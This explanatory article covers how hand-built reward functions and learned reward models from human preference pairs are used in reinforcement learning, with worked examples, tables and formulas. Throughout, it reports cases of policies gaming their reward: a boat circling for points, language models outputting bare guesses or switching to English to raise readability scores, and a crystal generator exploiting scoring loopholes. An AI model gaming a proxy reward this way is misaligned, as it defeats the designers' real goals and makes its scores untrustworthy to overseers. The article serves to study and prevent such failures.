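# Replacing hand-designed reward functions with reward models trained on human preference pairs

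## Reward functions, proxies and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, controllers for simulated robots and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots.

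The system being trained is the *policy*, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a robot, the actions are motor commands. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the response. The *reward function* assigns a number, the reward, to each action in each situation. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. Training raises this value, so the designer's intentions affect training only to the extent that the reward function expresses them.

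This matters because, for many tasks, designers cannot write down what they want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows a good formula for computing from them whether a table is clean. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a different difficulty with self-driving cars. The reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic law, but many of these are hard to measure, and someone must decide how to weigh them against each other.

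The *true objective* is what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the score that stands in for it during training. A *hand-built reward* is a proxy that a designer writes by hand, usually as a weighted sum of measurable terms. Proxies are often reasonable choices. Laidlaw and colleagues study a traffic simulator in which the true objective is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. As long as the cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The proxy becomes unreliable when training moves the policy away from the kind of behaviour the designer had in mind.

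### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a much-cited case in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

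The agent steered into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and kept knocking over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The fault lay in the score, not in the learning algorithm, which found a policy that scored very highly. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a small reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Unless such rewards have a particular mathematical form, they can change which policy is best, and in this game they made circling score higher than racing.

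*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates it with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, it might close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it might make messes to have more to clean.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the value of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its value under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

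J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the first reward and lowers the second. The boat race is an example if the first reward is the proxy, the second is the true objective, π is the policy that finishes the race, and π′ is the one that circles in the lagoon. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable, and training that raises the proxy reward cannot lower the true reward.

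Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms (attic, bedroom and kitchen), each of which its owner values at 1 when clean. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, because any change of plan that raises the proxy adds at least one counted room and loses at most the one uncounted room, so the true value never falls. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. It scores cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen at 0, but the owner values the first plan at 1 and the second at 2. A proxy that counts all three rooms equally can also be hackable. It is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks attic plus bedroom above the kitchen alone, even though the owner values the kitchen more. Roughly, a designer may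 leave details out if all of them together matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

Careful design yields an unhackable proxy in this example only because the robot has just eight possible plans. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. One that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy value but halves the true value.

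Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains some policy and all the policies sufficiently close to it, two reward functions are unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Neither case is much use to a designer, because a reward that values every policy equally gives no training signal, and a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does is presumably about as hard to write as the true objective.

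The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over all combinations of situation and action, of each combination's reward multiplied by the number of times the policy is expected to reach it. One can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these expected visit counts, and each reward function as a uniform slope over the space of points. If two slopes point in different directions, some step goes up one and down the other. If the set of policies has room for a small step in any direction, that step leads to another policy in the set that scores higher on one reward function and lower on the other, so the two reward functions are hackable.

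The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy value is within any fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists, subject to a small technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original statement. This exception probably matters little in practice, because the policies are neural networks that output probabilities, and training can shift those probabilities by very small amounts.

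Designers have less reason to worry about this than the theorem might suggest. Skalse and colleagues are clear that training could exploit a hackable proxy but need not. They call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts every pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach. It is also symmetric, so a dishwashing robot's reward function is hackable if the robot could in principle solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, which is not a practical concern. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose a looser test. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and they count it as reward hacking only when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. Both definitions are in current use. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies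 the stricter one to models that train on automatic checks of their answers, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on the looser one.

### The proposal: learn the score from comparisons

Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. People who cannot write a formula for good racing can still tell it from bad racing. Researchers therefore show a person two outputs of the policy for the same task and ask which is better. They collect many such *preference pairs* and train a second neural network, the *reward model*, to score outputs so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning on that score instead of the hand-written terms. Christiano and colleagues did this with short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games.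 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did it with the responses of the language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The theorem about hackable rewards applies here too, because it does not depend on where a reward function came from. A reward model is a proxy for the judgements of the people who labelled the pairs, and those judgements are themselves a proxy for what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and they recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before deployment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) says that learning from feedback helps to avoid the most obvious errors of specification,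 but that reward hacking still occurs, even in simple environments. Replacing the human judges does not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys rewards based on human labels, on the verdicts of other AI models and on automatic checks such as unit tests, and finds a gap between proxy and true objective in all of them. Reward models trained on preference pairs therefore have different errors from hand-built rewards, and these may be smaller or harder to exploit.

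### Best-of-n, PPO and KL divergence

The risk of reward hacking depends largely on how strongly the policy is optimized against the reward model's score. Two common ways to optimize against the score are reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and a common measure of how far the policy has moved is its KL divergence from the initial policy.

The simpler way is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from a fixed policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n gives the kept output a higher score on average, but requires generating more outputs for every one that the user sees.

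*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced *proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. PPO updates the policy in rounds. In each round, the current policy produces a batch of outputs and the reward function scores them. PPO then estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely, passing over the same batch several times. Repeated passes can easily change the policy too much and ruin it, so PPO limits the change. It tracks the ratio between each action's new probability and its probability at the start of the round. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band (0.8 to 1.2, say) in the direction favoured by the reward, moving it further does not improve the objective that PPO maximises. If a better-than-expected action started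 the round with a probability of 10 per cent, for example, raising it above 12 per cent brings no further improvement until the next round. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with this band averaged 0.82, and the version with no limit averaged −0.39.

The brake limits each round, but many small rounds can still move a policy far from its starting point. *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures that distance. Each output has one probability under the trained policy and another under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the trained policy's outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a starting policy answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability,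 a trained policy that answers "yes" nine times in ten is at a KL divergence of about 0.37 from it, and one that always answers "yes" is at about 0.69.

Picking the best of n outputs amounts to a new policy with different probabilities, so best-of-n also has a KL divergence from the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for it. This comes to 0.19 for the best of two, about 6 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000, so the distance grows very slowly with the number of samples. With PPO, designers often limit the distance by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a "divergence budget", under which the policy may raise the learned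 reward as far as it can while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays below a fixed amount.

There are two standing objections to the proposal. One is the cost of the labels, which is highest where only an expert can tell which of two outputs is better. The other is *over-optimisation*, which means optimising a learned reward past the point where performance on the true objective starts to fall.

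## How hand-built reward terms are exploited

A designer who writes a reward by hand can make a mistake when deciding which outcomes matter, choosing a measurable proxy for each, or setting how much each proxy counts toward the total reward.

Suppose a hospital trains a language model to write discharge summaries, which tell a patient's regular doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. The designer wants them accurate, complete and properly laid out. A program can check the layout, but it cannot easily check the rest. The designer therefore lists ten key terms for each patient, such as the diagnosis and the names of drugs, and has the program count how many of them appear. The reward is

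2 × (share of the ten key terms mentioned) + 1 if the format is valid.

Summary A is accurate and validly formatted but mentions only seven of the ten terms, so it scores 2 × 0.7 + 1 = 2.4. Summary B is validly formatted and mentions all ten terms, so it scores 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.0, but it misstates them. For example, it lists a drug that the doctors stopped as one the patient should keep taking. A medical expert prefers A, but training on this reward makes summaries like B more likely.

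Changing the weights would not help, because B mentions more key terms than A and has an equally valid format, so it scores higher under any positive weight on key terms. The designer would have to add a term that detects misstatements, which requires a program that can tell whether a sentence about a patient is true. The designer counted key terms because no such program was available.

### Three kinds of error

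*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the flaws in hand-built, or proxy, rewards into three kinds. *Misweighting* means the proxy has the right terms in the wrong proportions. An *ontological* error means the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as a count of key terms to measure whether a summary is complete and accurate. A *scope* error means the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

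Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy reward functions in four simulators. One simulates road traffic that includes a few self-driving cars, another a government's response to COVID-19, and another insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The last is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They trained policies on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. They then made the policies more capable, mainly by increasing the number of parameters in the neural network 100 to 10,000 times.

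| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
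| COVID-19 | Penalty for health cost too small | Misweighting | No | – |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. It fell with only one of the four misweighted proxies, but with four of the five that had ontological or scope errors. This suggests that errors in measurement are more dangerous than errors in weighting, though nine cases are too few to be sure.

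The sharp falls came with a change in behaviour. When the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto the main road, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck and the average commute became much longer. In the COVID-19 simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but caused political damage that the proxy did not measure.

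The insulin case is less clear-cut. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. The treatment cost more overall at the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, which were $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. They count this as a failure because they take the point of view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a richer patient might call it a success.

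In most of these cases, the proxy correlated strongly with the true reward, both early in training and at the end, and the policies exploited it anyway. Checking for correlation can therefore miss a bad proxy, but it still has some value, since the most highly correlated pairs of proxy and true reward showed no reward hacking and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most.

Later work has confirmed that policies also exploit written rewards in much larger systems. Greater capability can help a policy find an exploit, but it can also make the policy less likely to use it. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained two language models on mathematics problems with a weight of 0.9 on a correct answer and 0.1 on a negative one, although only about 5 per cent of the right answers were negative. The model with 4 billion parameters kept solving problems almost as well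 as one trained on correctness alone. The model with 1.7 billion parameters gave negative answers 99.9 per cent of the time and solved almost nothing, probably because correct answers were harder for it to produce and the small bonus was easy to earn.

### Tuning by trial and error

Designers rarely get a reward right at the first attempt, so they train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the terms or weights, and train again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. Eight author teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had written a weighted sum and tuned it by hand until the policy drove acceptably.

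The rewards that came out of this process often ranked simple outcomes wrongly. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both totals for nine of the rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They also worked out how often a car could crash before its reward fell below that of a parked car. To take invented numbers, if a safe arrival earns 100 points, a crash costs 100 and staying parked earns nothing, a car that crashes on 49 trips out of 100 still beats a parked one. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and the strictest accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

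A practical reason for small crash penalties is that a policy that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves. They think trial and error catches spectacular failures, which may be why they found nothing in this literature as blatant as the boat circling in its lagoon. Subtler faults remain, such as one team's racing cars taking poor lines through corners because they were rewarded for staying in the middle of the track.

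A reward tuned in this way may also work only with the algorithm the designer used to tune it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Each reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of these functions by how well the resulting agents did at the task. When they changed the learning algorithm or its settings, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old one.

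Thirty experts then chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for the same task. Of these, 68 per cent overfitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they had chosen, and 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted. The experts tended to treat each number as a grade for how good a situation is, while the algorithm adds the numbers up over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. The order is sensible, but an agent that stands beside the water and keeps drinking collects nearly 0.9 on most steps. An agent that goes back and forth to eat gets −1 for every thirsty step of the walk, so its total is lower.

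Language models now do some of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes several reward functions as code, an algorithm trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the most successful reward function. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, eight candidate rewards produced policies with success rates from 0 to 89 per cent. Most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust their coefficients, which probably explains why each extra round helps less. Only four of 30 refinements to the procedure clearly helped.

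Faster search raises the score but does not necessarily improve the behaviour. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, but the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Both raters were among the study's own authors, though this matters less because the behaviour was so extreme. The benchmark's reward was at least partly at fault, because simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock on the spot scored about as well. In another task, a simulated robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

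### Five exploits in a crystal generator

Papers usually report only the final reward, so outsiders seldom see the failures that shaped it. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, however, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) describe every version of their reward and how the policy exploited it. Their policy generates crystals by choosing the elements, the positions of the atoms and the shape of the repeating cell. They wanted new materials stable enough to exist.

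They trained it with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO draws a group of outputs (here 16) from the same starting point, then makes each one more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

The first reward measured how little the atoms moved when a simulation let them settle, on the theory that atoms in a stable crystal should hardly move. The policy produced crystals whose atoms barely moved but whose energies were implausible. The team switched to formation energy, which measures how strongly the elements bind together. But a strongly bound crystal is unstable if the same elements have a more stable arrangement, and the policy increasingly produced strongly bound fluorides. Over 350 rounds, the share of its outputs containing fluorine rose from 14 to 91 per cent.

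The next version used the standard measure of stability, *energy above the hull*, which compares a crystal with the most stable combination of known materials made from the same elements. A value of zero or less means that no known competitor is more stable. The reward grew without limit as the value fell, and the policy moved to lithium-oxygen compositions with values far below zero. These values resulted from errors in the energy model and the small number of known competitors. The team capped the reward at zero, so that values below zero brought no extra reward.

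With the cap in place, the policy drifted towards oxygen and fluorine compounds with few known competitors, which were easy to beat. The fluorine share rose from 11 to 59 per cent. A penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy did not stop the drift. The team then gave neither credit nor penalty to crystals with fewer than 12 known reference materials near the hull, because their stability scores were unreliable. In test outputs, the fluorine share fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

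This fix created a new exploit. A crystal in the neutral zone could never score below average, so generating crystals there avoided the penalty, and the zone's share of the outputs rose from 19 to 58 per cent. Almost all the growth came from crystals of a single element, such as magnesium atoms packed in an unfamiliar way. These crystals have few reference materials, their energies are close to the hull, and their packing matches no database entry, so the benchmark counted them as new materials, although a chemist would not. The team then gave every single-element crystal the penalty reward of −1, and in their own tests the number counted as discoveries fell from 242 to 2 per 1,000 outputs.

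| Policy | Successes in 2,500 outputs, by the benchmark | Of these, single elements | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 336 (13.4%) | 7 | 329 |
| Without the single-element penalty | 939 (37.6%) | 502 | 437 |
| Full reward | 1,138 (45.5%) | 4 | 1,134 |

The flawed reward nearly tripled the yield on the benchmark, but raised the yield of compounds by a third. The repaired reward more than tripled the yield of compounds. Prakash and colleagues checked 67 stability claims with quantum-mechanical calculations not used in the reward, and confirmed 63. However, the benchmark also counts crystals slightly above the hull as successes. The trained policy produced 7 new materials that were fully stable, compared with 8 before training. The share of outputs that passed basic structural checks fell from 94 to 70 per cent, and nearly a quarter of the successes still relied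 on few reference materials.

A further experiment supports Booth and colleagues' warning about moving rewards between systems. The reward used to train Chemeleon2, a rival generator, did not depend on the number of elements in a crystal. This left a loophole for single-element crystals, but they made up only 1 per cent of Chemeleon2's successes because its design rarely produced them. When Prakash and colleagues trained their own generator with the same reward, the share rose to 7.5 per cent.

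### Why the written weights are not the effective ones

GRPO adds a difficulty that a designer cannot see by reading the reward. It turns each output's reward r into an *advantage*, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that output's probability:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Only differences within the group count, so a term's influence depends on how much it varies there as well as on its weight. Take four discharge summaries for the same patient, scored with the formula above:

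| Key terms mentioned | Valid format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | 2.4 | +0.78 |
| 7 | No | 1.4 | −1.18 |
| 8 | Yes | 2.6 | +1.18 |
| 8 | No | 1.6 | −0.78 |

The designer gave key terms twice the weight of format. But in this group, the key-term part of the reward varies between 1.4 and 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the format part varies between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Format therefore has five times the influence of key terms. If the policy later learns to get the format right every time, the format part stops varying and has no influence, whatever its weight. So the effective weights differ from prompt to prompt and change during training.

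Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved the general result. For large groups and uncorrelated terms, the correlation between a term and the advantage equals the term's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. In the example, this correlation is about 0.2 for key terms and 0.98 for format. They also trained language models to translate English into readable Japanese, scoring accuracy and readability separately. The readability score varied more, so GRPO raised it at the expense of accuracy. One model, Llama, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by answering in English.

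Their remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each term separately within the group and then adds the results, so that every term has roughly equal influence. A language model judge preferred the resulting Japanese translations to those of the untrained Llama model 69 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for ordinary GRPO. But designers do not always want equal influence. In the discharge example, the designer asked for a ratio of two to one and got one to five; MO-GRPO would give one to one. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting the terms after standardising them, but they did not test this.

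Li and colleagues rewarded language models for correct answers to mathematics problems and for answers shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Both rewards are reasonable, and short correct solutions exist, but the 4-billion-parameter model learned to output a bare guess of about nine tokens. It solved 22 per cent of test problems within four attempts, against 63 per cent for the same model trained on correctness alone. Giving the two rewards equal influence with MO-GRPO did not fix the problem, and that model also ended at 22 per cent.

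The policy exploits one reward because it is easier to earn than the other. Suppose an answer earns one point for being short and one for being right. A bare guess is always short and never right, while a careful solution is right 60 per cent of the time and never short. Guessing then averages 1 point and careful work averages 0.6. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with two rewards, that any rule that treats the two alike will drive the policy to the easier one, even if the policy starts out favouring the harder one.

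Giving brevity a weight of 0.1, against 0.9 for correctness, did not stop the 4-billion-parameter model from collapsing to guesses of nine tokens, even though careful work then averages a reward of 0.54 and guessing 0.1. On a hard problem, every answer in the group may be wrong, so short answers get a reward of 0.1 and long ones get 0. If half the answers are short, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.05. Standardisation then gives the short answers an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, exactly as it would if brevity had a weight of 1. A variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation also collapsed when the two rewards had equal weight, so standardisation is not the only cause.

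Li and colleagues had success with a different formula, which gave nothing for a wrong answer of any length, half a point for a correct long answer and a full point for a correct short one. The model trained with it solved 58 per cent of the problems, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone. This formula is still a hand-built reward, and it needs one term that the designer can trust enough to put ahead of the others. In these experiments that term was correctness, which a program could check by comparing each answer with the known solution.

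### The case for hand-built terms

The same studies also show why designers keep writing rewards by hand. A computer can apply a written reward to any number of outputs. Prakash and colleagues scored about 48,000 crystals in their final training run without a human label. People can also read a written reward and check it for faults. Knox and colleagues did arithmetic on published formulas and details from their authors, and found that seven rewards favoured a crash, without training any policies. They recommend several such checks, including looking for missing terms and for terms that count the same outcome twice.

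Once someone has found a fault, the correction can be small and precise. When Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama to translate into Chinese, ordinary GRPO produced text in other languages 69 per cent of the time. They added a large penalty whenever a language detector did not recognise the output as Chinese, and the figure fell to 1.2 per cent. The judge then preferred GRPO's translations to those of the untrained model 72 per cent of the time, close to the 74 per cent for MO-GRPO. The penalty on single-element crystals was just as simple. It worked in three training runs with different random seeds, and the policy did not switch to another exploit.

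These repairs are possible when someone notices the exploit and can write a test for it, and preference pairs can also help to make them. A program can count the elements in a crystal, identify the language of a sentence or compare an answer with the known solution. The hospital has no such test for a summary that names the right drug but says the wrong thing about it. A doctor can still read the two summaries side by side and say which is better.

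## How preference pairs become a reward model

A preference pair records one choice between two outputs, such as a doctor preferring summary A to summary B. The reward model must learn from many such choices to assign a number to every output the policy might produce, including outputs that nobody has compared.

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, notes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. InstructGPT, from 2022, therefore remains one of the better documented cases.

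### Collecting the comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. They chose them partly by a screening test that measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers when ranking outputs and flagging sensitive text, with a rough cut-off of 75 per cent. The contractors therefore already shared some of the researchers' judgements when they began labelling.

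The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts. Customers wrote roughly 27,000 of them and labelers wrote the rest. For each prompt, a labeler saw four to nine outputs, mostly from versions of GPT-3 trained to imitate written examples of good answers. The labeler rated each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (for instance, whether it made up facts), and then ranked the outputs from best to worst. The reward model learned only from the rankings, and the team dropped tied pairs.

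A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 36 pairs from one ranking carry much less information than 36 pairs from different prompts, because each of the nine outputs appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass through it could update the network eight times on the same output. The network overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples closely but did worse on new ones.

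The team solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single element of a training batch. The network then scores each output once, and all the pairs contribute to the same update. This also saves computation, since nine outputs need nine passes through the network instead of 36.

The labels also depend on the instructions given to labelers. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to do the reverse in the final evaluation. If a hospital gave its doctors the first set of instructions, its reward model might score summary B too highly.

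### From a choice to a score

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952. It assigns each output a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength. If A is three times as strong as B, judges prefer A three times out of four.

A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so the strength of an output with score r is taken to be exp(r), the number e raised to the power r. This gives

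P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the *logistic function*, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. If it is zero, the chance is 50 per cent.

Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The *loss* for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is therefore

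loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs from each prompt, so a prompt with nine outputs counts no more than one with four.

Suppose an untrained reward model scores the inaccurate discharge summary B above the accurate summary A. The doctor prefers A, and training on that label moves the scores apart:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that the doctor prefers A | Loss |
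|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.9 | 33% | 1.10 |
| After training | 1.2 | 0.1 | 75% | 0.29 |

For comparison, a model that gave both summaries the same score would have a loss of 0.69. How strongly a pair pushes the two scores apart equals the probability that the model gives to the summary the labeler rejected, which is 0.67 before training and 0.25 after. Pairs where this probability is high therefore have the most influence, and these include pairs that a labeler got wrong.

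If 100 doctors compared A and B and 75 chose A, the loss would be lowest at a score difference of 1.10, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of choosing A. The difference measures how predictable the choice is, not how much better A is. If all 100 doctors preferred A because of a slightly neater layout, the difference that minimizes the loss would be very large.

Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. With one label per pair, the loss always falls a little further as the scores move apart, so the network can learn how predictable a choice is only from similar pairs. Ouyang and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data because further passes quickly led to overfitting. However, when Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models with different settings in *RewardBench 2*, eight of the eighteen best had made two passes.

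### What the pairs leave undetermined

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 11.2 and 10.1. The difference is still 1.1, so the probability and the loss do not change. The same holds for any constant added to all the scores for one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' own written answers had an average score of zero, but adding the same constant across the whole dataset cannot make scores comparable between prompts.

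This does not affect best-of-n, which compares outputs for the same prompt, but it means that a high score does not guarantee quality. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong. A hospital would have to check some summaries separately before it could pick a score above which they are safe to send.

Pairs also lose information about how strong a preference is. In Anthropic's early work on RLHF, labelers rated their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they preferred. Avoiding a clumsy sentence can therefore count as much as avoiding a dangerous error about a drug.

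More seriously, a pair does not record the judge's reason for choosing. Suppose summary A has 120 words and summary B has 180. A reward model that subtracts 0.02 for every word gives them scores of −2.4 and −3.6. The difference of 1.2 gives A a 77 per cent chance of being preferred and a loss of 0.26. This is slightly better than the trained scores above, although the model has learned only that shorter is better. A pair in which the accurate summary is longer would count against this rule, but if accurate summaries are usually shorter in the data, collecting more of the same data will not help much.

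Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much damage this can do in three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward. They used a program to label 52,326 pairs of robot runs according to that reward, trained a reward model on the pairs, and trained a policy on the reward model. They then compared this policy with one trained directly on the true reward.

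| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on reward model | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, when it should have rewarded bringing it closer to the mouth. Both rules increase the reward as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, but the learned rule scores a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth. In the reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun. The reward models scored these failed policies above the successful ones, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failures.

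Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, greatly improved the results on the reaching task. However, a designer who can list the irrelevant inputs already knows a good deal about the right reward. A reward model built from a language model encodes much more knowledge from the start, which may make such crude errors rarer, but its labels contain no more information about the judge's reasons.

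### How well the scores fit the labels

Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. A second group, hired from the same companies without a screening test, agreed on 77.3 per cent, so screening does not seem to explain the level of agreement.

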